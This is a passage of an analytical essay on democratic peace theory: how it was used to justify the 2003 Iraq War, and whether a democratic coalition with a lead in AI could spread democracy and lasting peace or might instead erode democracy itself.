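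AI could also advise dissidents directly, for example on organizing a protest or avoiding surveillance. Amodei argues that uncensored AI would give individuals powerful tools against repressive governments. The governments would have such tools too. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists strategic AI advisers among the technologies he fears in autocratic hands. If both sides get equally good advice, the government keeps the advantage of controlling the police.

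The most useful advice might be about what to do after the government falls or agrees to negotiate. Mansfield and Snyder recommend establishing the rule of law, impartial courts and election commissions, professional journalism and a competent civil service before pressing an autocrat to hold fully competitive elections. In his 2024 essay, Amodei suggests using AI to assist judges and to explain to citizens what the government legally owes them, which could help build these institutions. North, who is sceptical of most of the essay, also sees potential in testing AI alongside judges and juries. But AI can help build a fair court only if the people in power are willing to obey the court's rulings.

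### Pressure on isolated governments

Governments isolated by the entente strategy might take greater risks. Mansfield and Snyder describe leaders about to lose power as "gambling for resurrection", meaning that they provoke a foreign crisis despite poor odds because they have little left to lose. The Greek military government did this in 1974, when hardliners who feared a return to democracy pressed for union with Cyprus. A Chinese government that feared for its survival could gamble similarly over Taiwan, even if no democratic transition had begun.

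Amodei's offer of benefits avoids some of this danger, since a government that shares in the gains from AI has less reason to gamble. But it may also have less reason to reform, and prosperity does not ensure democracy. North notes that many countries have become richer under quite authoritarian governments, including some of the fast-growing East Asian economies that Amodei cites as models of development. South Korea and Taiwan later became democracies, while Singapore has kept the same ruling party since independence.

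### Why Amodei expects gradual change

Amodei expects the entente strategy to change autocracies over time, without an invasion. He is also optimistic because he thinks that simple moral intuitions, such as the idea that people should control their own lives, eventually lead to the rule of law and democracy. In his view, humanity was already heading that way, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and AI could speed this up.

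North replies that this progress may have stalled and that AI could make the problem worse. V-Dem counted more autocracies than democracies at the end of 2025, which supports the first part of his reply. A long-term tendency could survive a bad decade or two, but a coalition with a lead of a few years could not use it to predict whether China will become a democracy in time.

Downes and Monten's results are a reason to prefer Amodei's gradual approach over conquest, but they do not show that it would work. Mansfield and Snyder found that transitions that quickly produced a full democracy were much less dangerous than ones that stalled halfway, so AI's effect may depend on which parts of the process it speeds up. It could reduce the danger by speeding up the building of courts and fair elections, or increase it by bringing millions of people into politics within months while those institutions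 still took years to develop.

China has some advantages for a peaceful transition to democracy: a strong central state, a large industrial economy and a population that is more than 90% Han Chinese. But it has almost no experience of national democracy, and it is a major power. Mansfield and Snyder found that major powers were three to four times more likely than other states to enter wars, whether or not they were democratizing. Their theory implies that a transition would be safest if China's civil service, courts and chain of command kept working throughout. Using intelligence services to degrade the Chinese state from the inside could weaken those institutions.

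## The theory as an argument for the 2003 Iraq War

In 2003, the United States overthrew Iraq's dictator, Saddam Hussein, and tried to build a democracy in his place. President George W. Bush later defended this policy by saying that democracies do not fight each other. This is the best-known case of a government using democratic peace theory to justify a war, though historians disagree about how much the goal of spreading democracy influenced the decision to invade.

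### From journals to the White House

Bill Clinton had used the theory to justify his foreign policy a decade earlier. He declared a belief in the democratic peace as early as 1991, according to *Bill Clinton's 'Democratic Enlargement' and the Securitisation of Democracy Promotion* (Søndergaard, 2015). The Soviet collapse had left American foreign policy without a guiding purpose, and his administration proposed "democratic enlargement" to replace it. The United States would strengthen existing market democracies, help new ones, and oppose aggression by states hostile to democracy and markets. In his State of the Union address on 25 January 1994, Clinton said that supporting democracy elsewhere was the best way to build a durable peace because "democracies don't attack each other," according to the Miller Center's transcript.

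That is close to what researchers had found, if "don't" means "rarely". Clinton's officials often claimed more. Lake, his national security adviser, said democracies were "less likely to make war on us or on other nations", which is the disputed monadic claim. Søndergaard quotes another statement that democracies were also less likely to persecute their citizens, cause environmental catastrophes or engage in terrorism. Some of these claims may be true, but the finding about wars between democracies does not support them.

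Lake also said in September 1993 that the policy was "not a democratic crusade" (Los Angeles Times, 1993), and he expected other American interests to limit it. Søndergaard argues that the administration nevertheless made force easier to justify by treating the lack of democracy abroad as a threat to American security, and that it made this argument for intervening in Haiti in 1994 and Kosovo in 1999. His evidence comes mostly from public speeches, so it shows how officials defended the interventions rather than why they chose them.

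### What Bush said before and after the invasion

Bush made his case against Iraq in his *Address to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2002), delivered on 12 September. Most of the speech concerned Iraq's weapons and the resolutions it had broken. Near the end, he said that "free societies do not intimidate through cruelty and conquest". He listed five things Iraq had to do if it wanted peace, including giving up its weapons and ending the persecution of its people. He did not include elections in the list, though he mentioned them as a possible later result.

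On 26 February 2003, about three weeks before the invasion, Bush again began with weapons and terrorism in his *Remarks at the American Enterprise Institute Dinner* (2003). He then argued that a new government in Iraq would inspire other countries in the region, and that "stable and free nations do not breed the ideologies of murder". The quoted claim was about terrorism, and he did not say in either speech that democracies do not fight each other.

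Bush did say so after the invasion. On 2 October 2003, the weapons inspector David Kay told Congress that his team had found evidence of hidden programmes but no stockpiles of banned weapons. The next day, in his *Remarks at the Midwest Airlines Center in Milwaukee, Wisconsin* (2003), Bush said: "Free nations don't attack each other. Free nations don't develop weapons of mass destruction." The second sentence is false, since the United States, Britain, France and India have all developed nuclear weapons.

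Bush stated the theory most clearly on 12 November 2004, at a news conference with Tony Blair (*The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Tony Blair of the United Kingdom*, 2004). A reporter asked whether he could accept a Palestinian or Iraqi leader who was peaceful but not a democrat. Bush replied that he was "so strong on democracy" because "democracies don't go to war with each other", which he attributed to people in most societies disliking war. His explanation resembles Kant's argument about consent, which implies that a democracy should be reluctant to fight any country. Yet 20 months earlier Bush had ordered the invasion of Iraq, which had not attacked the United States.

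The order of these speeches supports Russett's conclusion in *Bushwhacking the Democratic Peace* (2005) that promoting the democratic peace was an after-the-fact justification for the war and did not appear to have been a principal goal beforehand. Owen gave the theory a larger role in *Who Says Democracies Don't Fight?* (2005). He thought Bush had bet his foreign policy on it, and noted that replacing Saddam with a democracy was central to the administration's rhetoric by the time the bombing began. Both can be partly right, because Bush promised a free Iraq before the war but made the theory's specific claim about relations between democracies in the later speeches. However, four speeches are a small sample and do not show what officials said in private.

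### Why historians disagree about the motive

*Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), a review of two decades of scholarship, divides researchers into a security school and a hegemony school. The security school, led by the historian Melvyn Leffler, holds that Bush mainly wanted to prevent another attack like those of 11 September 2001. Its members point out that Bush took office opposing nation-building and did little to topple Saddam in his first nine months. American power and ideals had hardly changed over the previous decade, so they attribute the invasion to the government's increased fear of terrorism. Leffler denies that Bush went to war to make Iraq democratic, and the political scientist Robert Jervis treats democracy as a secondary motive.

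The hegemony school believes the attacks gave the administration an opportunity to preserve or extend American dominance. Some members think the war's main purpose was to demonstrate power. Ahsan Butt, for example, quotes defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld saying on the day of the attacks that the United States needed to bomb somewhere besides Afghanistan to prove it was "big and strong". Others, including Stephen Walt and Patrick Porter, think the administration wanted to turn the Middle East into a region of capitalist democracies. They cite Bush's speech of February 2003 and the 2002 National Security Strategy, which called freedom, democracy and free enterprise the "single sustainable model for national success".

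The two schools interpret much of the same evidence differently, because most of the documents are still secret. Leffler relies heavily on interviews with former officials, who have an obvious interest in saying they acted out of fear for the country's safety. His critics rely more on what those officials wrote and believed before 2001, but this does not prove that the officials acted on their long-held wishes. Better records may not settle the matter, because according to Inkstick's *The Iraq War Wasn't Simply a Mistake*, the administration never held a National Security Council meeting or wrote an options paper on whether to invade.

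Concern for democracy alone does not explain well why the administration chose Iraq, since it kept working with friendly autocracies such as Saudi Arabia and Egypt. Ideas about democracy may have had more influence on what officials expected after the invasion. Michael MacDonald, another scholar in the review, argues that liberal idealism convinced them that Iraqis would quickly adopt democracy once Saddam was gone. If he is right, those ideas led officials to underestimate how difficult the war would be, even if they went to war out of fear or ambition.

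### How a finding became a conviction

Piki Ish-Shalom, a political theorist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has tried to explain how the democratic peace finding changed as it entered politics. He developed his account in a 2006 article, *The civilization of clashes* (2007), and a 2013 book for the University of Michigan Press, and summarized it in *The Migration of Democratic Peace Theory*, published by E-International Relations.

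Researchers start with what Ish-Shalom calls a *theoretical construction*, which they keep testing and qualifying. Outside universities, it can become a *public convention*, which part of society takes for granted. Politicians and activists may then turn the convention into a *political conviction*, a strong belief that they feel they must act on. The finding that pairs of democracies have fought unusually few wars became the common assumption that democracies do not fight each other, and then the belief that the United States had to spread democracy to be safe.

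One of Ish-Shalom's examples is Benjamin Netanyahu, who told the US Congress in July 1996 that "modern democracies do not initiate aggression" and said everyone there already knew this. In 2002, Netanyahu presented democracy as the cure for terrorism. Ish-Shalom thinks Netanyahu was exploiting the theory's reputation, but that American neoconservatives, who wanted to use their country's power to spread democracy, sincerely believed the theory.

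He also thinks they were drawn to institutional explanations of the democratic peace. If elections and checks on leaders keep democracies from fighting each other, an occupying army might hope to set up both within a few years. The normative explanation, which credits habits of compromise, would have given them less reason for confidence, because an army cannot install habits in the same way.

Ish-Shalom's account fits Bush's speeches better than it fits some neoconservative writing. He criticizes Lawrence Kaplan and William Kristol for turning the finding into an absolute truth in their 2003 book on Iraq, but the sentence he quotes says that democracies "rarely, if ever" fight each other. Kaplan and Kristol kept the researchers' qualification but drew the wrong conclusions from the finding.

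The account also cannot explain the invasion by itself, because Clinton's officials shared the conviction but did not invade Iraq. Ish-Shalom accepts that the theory was only one of several causes and that the September 11 attacks left Bush looking for a new strategy, which the neoconservatives had ready.

### Russett's objection and the theorists' responsibility

Bruce Russett, whose studies with Zeev Maoz and John Oneal provided much of the evidence for the theory, objected in the magazine Commonweal in December 2004. He wrote that those who helped develop the theory had consistently opposed a policy of "fight them, beat them, and make them democratic". He added that some of them felt like the scientists who built the atomic bomb to defeat Hitler and then saw the United States use it on Japanese civilians.

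Supporters of the war often pointed to West Germany and Japan. Russett replied that the United States had fought those countries because they attacked, and only afterwards set out to make them democracies. Most of their citizens had also stopped seeing the old governments as legitimate. Iraq was poor after years of war and sanctions, had deep ethnic and religious divisions, depended on oil and had no history of democracy. In his 2005 article, Russett argued that UN peacekeepers and regional organizations had been more successful at spreading democracy. That comparison may make them look more effective than they are, since peacekeepers often arrive after the two sides have agreed to stop fighting.

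As Owen pointed out, the finding that democracies do not fight each other has no practical implications without another premise, such as that the United States can make Iraq a democracy at an acceptable cost. Political scientists had no agreed theory of how countries become democratic, and many doubted that premise.

Russett's "consistently" was too strong for the field as a whole, since researchers who accepted the democratic peace finding disagreed about the invasion. Rudolph Rummel, another leading researcher in the field, strongly supported the war, according to a Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) review of Ish-Shalom's book.

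Ish-Shalom thinks it is not enough for theorists to say that politicians misused their work. He does not hold the theorists directly accountable for the war, but argues that they have a "task responsibility" to examine whether the way they present a theory invites abuse. He accuses them of abandoning the democratic peace to ideologues and politicians. This criticism has some force because this use of the theory was foreseeable. A president had cited it in a State of the Union address nine years before the invasion, and his officials had already stretched it to cover terrorism.

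But some researchers did try to limit how governments used the theory. Mansfield and Snyder first published their warning about democratizing states in 1995, and the Bush administration still used the theory to argue for the war. It seems fair to expect theorists to explain the limits of a finding publicly once governments begin to rely on it, but not to blame them when a government ignores the explanation.

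### The results for Iraq and the region

According to *Iraq After Twenty Years*, an essay in Liberties, more than 200,000 Iraqis died in the occupation and the violence that followed, and almost nine million, about a third of the prewar population, fled their homes. The essay calls Iraq a "struggling young democracy" whose constitution and elections still reflect the occupation, but Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties around the world, classed Iraq as "Not Free" in its 2025 report. Iraq has held repeated parliamentary elections and changed prime ministers without a coup, but powerful militias operate partly outside the government's control.

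Iraq's example did not spread democracy through the region as Bush had hoped. In 2004, Russett counted all of Iraq's six neighbours except Turkey as dictatorships. None of those five has become an established democracy since, and Turkey has become more authoritarian. Islamic State, which grew out of the insurgency in Iraq, seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014.

Owen, drawing on Mansfield and Snyder, warned that a half-democratic Iraq might attack its neighbours. Saddam had invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990, but Iraq's new governments did not invade any neighbours in the two decades after 2003. Their elections may partly explain this, but Iraq was also too weak and divided to invade anyone.

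Even a quick and complete success might not have made the region calmer at first. If Iraq had become a stable democracy, its relations with Turkey, Israel and the United States would have become relations between democracies. But its relations with the five neighbouring dictatorships would have become mixed pairs, the most dangerous kind. At Quackenbush and Rudy's yearly rates (0.32% for two autocracies, 1.08% for a mixed pair and 0.35% for two democracies), the number of disputes Iraq could expect with these eight countries in a century would be:

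- as an autocracy: (5 × 0.32) + (3 × 1.08) = 4.84
- as a democracy: (5 × 1.08) + (3 × 0.35) = 6.45

These rates are averages, and Saddam was more aggressive than most autocrats, so removing him could still have reduced the danger. But that would be a reason to replace him with almost any less aggressive leader, democratic or not.

### Where the argument failed, and what recurs with AI

To get from the democratic peace to the invasion, a supporter of the war had to add several claims:

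1. *Democracies are peaceful in general, and do not produce terrorism or weapons of mass destruction.* The finding covers only wars between democracies.
2. *An invading army can make Iraq a stable democracy at an acceptable cost.* The cost was enormous, and Iraq's democracy is still weak.
3. *Iraq's neighbours will follow its example.* None of the neighbouring dictatorships became an established democracy.
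4. *The transition will be safe.* Iraq fell into civil war.
5. *The later peace will outweigh the harm done by the war.* The deaths were certain to come first, and the regional peace never arrived.

The mistaken belief that Iraq had stockpiles of banned weapons is not on this list because it did not come from the theory.

The proposals for a democratic lead in AI mostly leave out the second claim. Neither Amodei nor Aschenbrenner proposes to invade and occupy an autocracy, so the evidence from Iraq does not directly count against their proposals. Amodei's plan to subvert autocracies comes closer to the Iraq case, since it could weaken a government without providing a better one.

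The fifth claim also changes, because a race for AI does not have to begin with a war. It does risk harm, such as a preventive attack by China, but advocates can reasonably argue that a Chinese lead would be even riskier. Bush also argued that waiting was more dangerous than acting, and he was wrong about the threat.

The first claim recurs whenever someone treats peace among democracies as evidence that democracies would use an AI lead with restraint. Iraq is a counterexample, since two established democracies, the United States and Britain, led the invasion. The third claim recurs in Amodei's hope that his coalition will keep growing, though he relies more on benefits and pressure than on a single inspiring example. The fourth claim would matter again if the strategy brought down autocratic governments, even without an invasion.

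Unlike Bush, Amodei and Aschenbrenner do not cite the theory. Ish-Shalom's account suggests this may be because they take it for granted, as people rarely cite such beliefs. But the omission would make just as much sense if they based their case on other grounds.

Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive technological lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Twelve years later, the United States fought Iraq again with an even larger lead and overthrew its government in about three weeks. That lead won the invasion, but it did not let the United States control what kind of country Iraq became.

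## Whether an AI-strong coalition could bring a world of peaceful democracies

The most ambitious case for a democratic lead in AI is that a coalition of democracies would grow until every state was a democracy, and war would end because democracies do not fight each other. This would not require an invasion like the one in Iraq. It is the most hopeful reading of Amodei's "eternal 1991". Even if every autocracy became a democracy peacefully, which the record of transitions makes doubtful, the world's democracies would have to remain democratic and stay at peace with no autocracies left to unite them.

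### Kant's federation and his warning

Kant wanted republics to end war by joining a federation that could not make laws for its members or force them to obey. It would exist only to keep the peace and protect each member's freedom. He thought reason called for a world republic, but he settled for a federation because he expected states to refuse to give up their independence.

Kant warned against a different route to peace, a "universal monarchy" in which one state absorbs all the others. He believed that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a world empire would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred separate states, even at the risk of war.

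The coalition that Amodei described in 2026 is close to Kant's federation in design, since members keep authority over their own affairs and other countries can join. But a state that stayed out of Amodei's coalition would lose access to chips and face a militarily superior bloc, whereas one outside Kant's federation would miss only its protection. Members would also depend on whichever of them had the most powerful AI. If that member began giving the others orders, the coalition would become more like a universal monarchy.

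### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) gives one of the most concrete designs for such a coalition, based loosely on the rules for nuclear technology. Members would hold their most advanced AI systems to common safety standards and share the benefits, especially with poorer countries. They would also work together to prevent non-members from getting high-risk AI.

The coalition's power would come from chips. O'Keefe notes that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them.

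Member states would negotiate the standards, a central organization would publish them, and each member would write them into its own law. Inspectors and other members would check compliance, as they do for nuclear safety and money laundering. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and AI software, a penalty with no equivalent in Kant's federation.

Benefits for members could include cheap access to AI models, computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe warns that a country could accept chips or a copy of a model, leave the coalition and keep them. The coalition could avoid this by providing access that it can switch off, but poorer members would then depend on the countries that control that access. O'Keefe wants procedures to check the "unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", though he does not specify those procedures.

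He also admits that the design works best if private companies build most advanced AI, because governments may not regulate their own projects strictly. This is a serious weakness for a coalition that also seeks military superiority, since its most dangerous systems might well be government projects.

O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join. He thinks membership should be open to most states that accept the rules, and that the arrangement would be much weaker without China if China learned to make its own advanced chips. Admitting China might make AI safer and give China less reason to attack, but the coalition would then include pairs of states in which one is a democracy and the other an autocracy. The design doesn't require an autocratic member to become a democracy.

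Proposals for American chip policy already include autocracies as partners. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended sorting countries into tiers, with better treatment for partners such as India, and using chips to make deals with "geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended continuing to develop data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. V-Dem classifies India as an electoral autocracy and Saudi Arabia as a closed one. These partnerships may be good strategy, but turning the partners into democracies would take a separate effort.

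### What happens as democracy spreads

If the risk of conflict for each kind of pair never changed, the systemic democratic peace would be a matter of arithmetic. At Quackenbush and Rudy's yearly rates for militarized disputes, which are about three times as high for mixed pairs as for pairs with the same kind of government, the average risk across all pairs would be:

| Share of states that are democracies | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
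|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly risk per pair | 0.32% | 0.61% | 0.71% | 0.62% | 0.35% |

About half of all states are democracies today, so on these figures the world is close to its most dangerous mix of democracies and autocracies, and each additional democracy should help. But going from 50% to 75% democracies lowers the risk by only 12%, while going from 75% to 100% lowers it by a further 44%. A fully democratic world would have about as many disputes as a fully autocratic one, though it should have fewer wars.

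Some researchers argue that the risks fall as democracy spreads. *Evolution in Democracy-War Dynamics*, by Sara McLaughlin Mitchell, Scott Gates and Håvard Hegre, proposes that democratic ways of settling disputes become normal worldwide once enough states are democracies. Democratization might still increase war at first and reduce it only after a threshold.

Mitchell, Gates and Hegre studied how democracy affects war using a Kalman filter, a statistical method that lets the estimated effect change from year to year. They found that democratization reduced war worldwide and that this effect grew over time. They also found that democratization tended to follow war, which they explain by the fact that democracies win more of their wars and defeated states often change their form of government. Democracy may therefore have spread partly through the kind of great war that the coalition is supposed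 to prevent.

*The Kantian Peace* (Oneal and Russett, 1999) found that high levels of democracy in the world reduced the risk of conflict between all pairs of states from 1885 to 1992, even pairs without a democracy. But *Ripples from the Waves?* (Crescenzi and Enterline, 1999) examined 1816 to 1992 and found that the strength and even the direction of this relationship varied between regions and periods. It concluded that regions were more promising to study than the world as a whole. Democracy's worldwide effect is hard to isolate because there is only one world to study, and its trade, wealth and weapons all changed while democracy spread.

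Economic development is the main rival explanation for the decline in conflict. Gartzke and Weisiger (2014) argued in *Under Construction* that it explains the decline better than the spread of democracy does. *Built to last* (2016) reported errors in their tests and found, after correcting them, that a "materially strong" community of democracies makes militarized conflict less likely.

That finding is useful to advocates of a democratic lead because it concerns the power of democracies as well as their number. A lead in AI could make the democratic community stronger even if no autocracy became a democracy. But the finding comes from a world where democracies were never strong enough to overwhelm every rival, so it may not hold for a decisive lead.

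### Friends without a common enemy

Erik Gartzke and Alex Weisiger also doubt that the peace between democracies would last if democracy prevailed. In *Permanent Friends?* (2012), a manuscript of an article published the next year, they argue that democracies cooperate partly because autocracies threaten them. As autocracies become rarer and weaker, democracies need each other less, and their disagreements over other matters become more important. Similarly, Yugoslavia and China both fell out with the Soviet Union despite their shared communist ideology.

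A computer simulation of 50 states illustrates the argument. Each state has a label, "democracy" or "autocracy", and a position on some other issue, such as economic policy. States prefer others that resemble them, but a shared label counts for less as it becomes more common. In each round, one state conquers another and replaces the conquered state's regime with its own.

The labels have no other effect, yet a democratic peace appears. When democracies made up 3% to 46% of states, two democracies came into conflict in 0.57% of interactions, compared with 0.83% for two autocracies and 3.7% for a mixed pair. Over the full range of democracies' share of states, from 0% to 100%, pairs of democracies and pairs of autocracies were almost equally likely to fight. The simulation shows that being in the minority could make democracies peaceful towards each other, but it is not evidence that this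 happened in the real world.

Using records of disputes from 1816 to 2000, Gartzke and Weisiger report that the risk of a dispute between two democracies almost tripled as democracies grew from 3% to 46% of states, although the coefficients in their main model imply that it only doubled. The same coefficients imply that the risk between a full democracy and a full autocracy fell by about three quarters. When democracies made up 46% of states, the two kinds of pair had nearly the same risk.

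The results were similar when they measured democracies' share of world power instead of their number. If these results are right, a coalition with a large lead in AI might start to divide as soon as it felt safe, long before the last autocracy had become a democracy.

However, the evidence that democracies became more dangerous to each other is weak. When Gartzke and Weisiger added the calendar year to their model, the coefficient behind this increase was no longer statistically significant. The increase may reflect something else that changed over two centuries, such as better records of minor disputes. In their model, the danger between two autocracies also rises at the same rate as the danger between two democracies, although their own reasoning implies that autocracies should draw together as they become rare. Their finding that the gap between mixed pairs and similar pairs narrowed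 still held after they controlled for the year.

Dafoe, Oneal and Russett reached the opposite conclusion in 2013. According to *Democratic Peace Holds After Correcting Data and Imputation Errors*, a summary of their article, they thought Gartzke and Weisiger's tests did not directly address the question. After correcting errors in the data, they found that pairs of democracies had become more peaceful as the share of democracies grew after 1816. Their account of the past is more believable, given the problems with the original model, but it does not settle what would happen if the autocracies disappeared.

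### Why history cannot settle it

No one has data on a world without autocracies because there has never been one. Democracies made up at most 46% of states in Gartzke and Weisiger's data, and slightly more than half at their 2016 peak in V-Dem's. For as long as democracies have been numerous, they have had powerful autocratic rivals.

A forecast for a world in which 100% of states are democracies therefore depends on how a researcher extrapolates beyond the evidence. With Quackenbush and Rudy's fixed rates, the average risk of a dispute would fall by about half from today's level. If Gartzke and Weisiger's coefficients held up to 100%, the risk between two democracies would be about 2.5 times as high as it was when democracies were 46% of states. Gartzke and Weisiger call their own projection speculative, and point out that optimistic forecasts are just as speculative.

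The closest substitute for a world of democracies is a region where every country is one. V-Dem's data show only one such region, Western Europe and North America. Its members have not fought a war with each other for decades, which is encouraging. But for most of that time they had the Soviet Union or Russia as a common rival and the United States as a protector, so the region does not show how democracies behave without either. The dispute over Greenland, also within the region, shows that democracies can still quarrel over territory.

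### Whether the democracies would last

A permanent peace between democracies also requires that they stay democratic, but democracy is currently declining. Nord and colleagues count eight fewer democracies in 2025 than in 2016. They find 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic. Twenty-eight of the 44 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have since become autocracies.

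The United States and Britain are among the declining democracies. In the United States, the score for how well the legislature limits the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in more than 100 years. The electoral parts of American democracy remained stable, so voters can still change course. Brazil and Poland, meanwhile, are reversing earlier declines, and South Korea's democracy survived its president's attempt to impose martial law in 2024.

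Even a small yearly risk adds up. Suppose each democracy has a 1% chance of breaking down in any year, whatever happens to the others. The probability that *n* democracies all survive for 50 years is:

0.99^(50 × n)

If each democracy independently has a 1% chance per year of ceasing to be democratic, one democracy has about a 61% chance of remaining democratic for 50 years. The chance that two democracies both remain democratic is about 37%, and the chance that thirty all do is about 3 in 10 million. If the yearly risk were only 0.1%, the chance for all thirty would still be about 22%.

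The 1% figure is illustrative, but it is not obviously too high. Democracy Without Borders lists three countries that fell from democracy to autocracy in V-Dem's latest ratings: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Zambia. That is about 3% of democracies in a single year. Three other countries moved from autocracy to democracy, and many of these countries are close to the dividing line, so established democracies should be safer.

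The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because countries can become democracies again. If 1% of democracies broke down each year and 5% of autocracies became democracies, the world would settle at about 83% democracies. Roughly 149 of the 179 states would be democracies at any time. Mixed pairs would fall from 50% of all pairs today to 28%, which would be a real improvement but would not end war.

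Breakdowns may also depend on each other. Gartzke and Weisiger cite research suggesting that democracies survive better when democracy is widespread, so the risk could fall as the coalition grew. But one important breakdown could then endanger other democracies.

Whether democracies recover may matter even more than how often they break down. If AI surveillance made autocracies impossible to overthrow, as Amodei fears, every breakdown would be permanent. If 1% of democracies then broke down each year, half would be gone after 69 years.

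### How automation could weaken democracy

Von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026) reviews research on why ruling elites agreed to share power. Governments needed large armies, and citizens with political rights were easier to recruit, which may be why European countries passed many of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Industrialists needed educated workers, which gave those workers bargaining power. Where wealth was fairly equal and owners could move it abroad, elites also had less to fear from voters' power to tax them.

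Advanced AI could reverse each of these conditions. If machines do most of the fighting and work, elites may see elections as a burden that doesn't benefit them. If a few people own most of the AI, they will have more to lose from redistribution and more reason to block it. AI could also make it easier to watch and suppress opponents. Von Knebel thinks the greatest dangers are automation of work and rising inequality, and that military automation would make them worse.

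This is a plausible forecast based on a literature review, not a test of what automation does to democracies. Democracy may also last for different reasons than those that led elites to grant the vote. Costa Rica abolished its army in the late 1940s and the United States ended conscription in 1973, and both remained democracies for decades afterwards. But both still needed their citizens' work and taxes, as every democracy so far has.

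### Could AI make democracies sturdier?

AI might also strengthen democracies, most obviously by making them richer. Von Knebel cites a study by Boese and colleagues that found economic development makes a democracy less likely to begin declining. If AI brings rapid growth and many people share in it, the yearly risk could fall well below 1%. Amodei hopes AI will help courts and citizens, which could also strengthen democracies, since people who are treated fairly have more reason to defend the system.

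But the same study found that wealth does not protect a democracy once it has begun to decline, and that only about a fifth of declining democracies avoid breaking down. Growth from AI could therefore come too late to protect the United States and Britain. Growth that made most workers unnecessary could also increase the inequality that von Knebel fears.

The coalition could help by making good government a condition of membership. A government that expected to lose access to AI chips if it jailed the opposition would have a strong reason not to. *Chips for Peace* proposes expelling members that break AI safety rules, and a coalition could add democratic standards. But membership in a group of democracies does not always keep a country democratic. By V-Dem's classification, Hungary became an electoral autocracy in 2018 while it was a member of the European Union.

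Expulsion would be hardest to use against the most important member. The Netherlands and Taiwan control essential parts of chip production, so they could put some pressure on a United States that stopped being a democracy. But Taiwan depends on American military support, and the chips the United States already had would keep working. If a leading country had a 1% chance each year of ceasing to be a democracy, the chance of this happening within 50 years would be about 39%. If the country had a decisive advantage in AI by then, the number of other democracies in the coalition might make little difference.

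Katzke and Futerman think winning a race to superintelligence would make a breakdown of democracy more likely. Any system powerful enough to defeat foreign militaries would also give the people who controlled it enormous power at home. A race would make this worse, because the government would have to develop the system quickly and in secret, without public debate. They conclude that an American project would probably undermine the democracy it was meant to protect.

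That conclusion is less certain if several companies or countries have similar systems, or if laws divide control of the most powerful one. But with these safeguards, the advantage would be smaller or more widely shared than the decisive lead that would let the coalition reshape the world. An undemocratic leader with such a lead could establish something close to Kant's universal monarchy. Kant expected an empire of that size to fall apart because it could not govern effectively. AI might remove that limit because, as von Knebel points out, it could let a central government process far more information than Soviet planners could.
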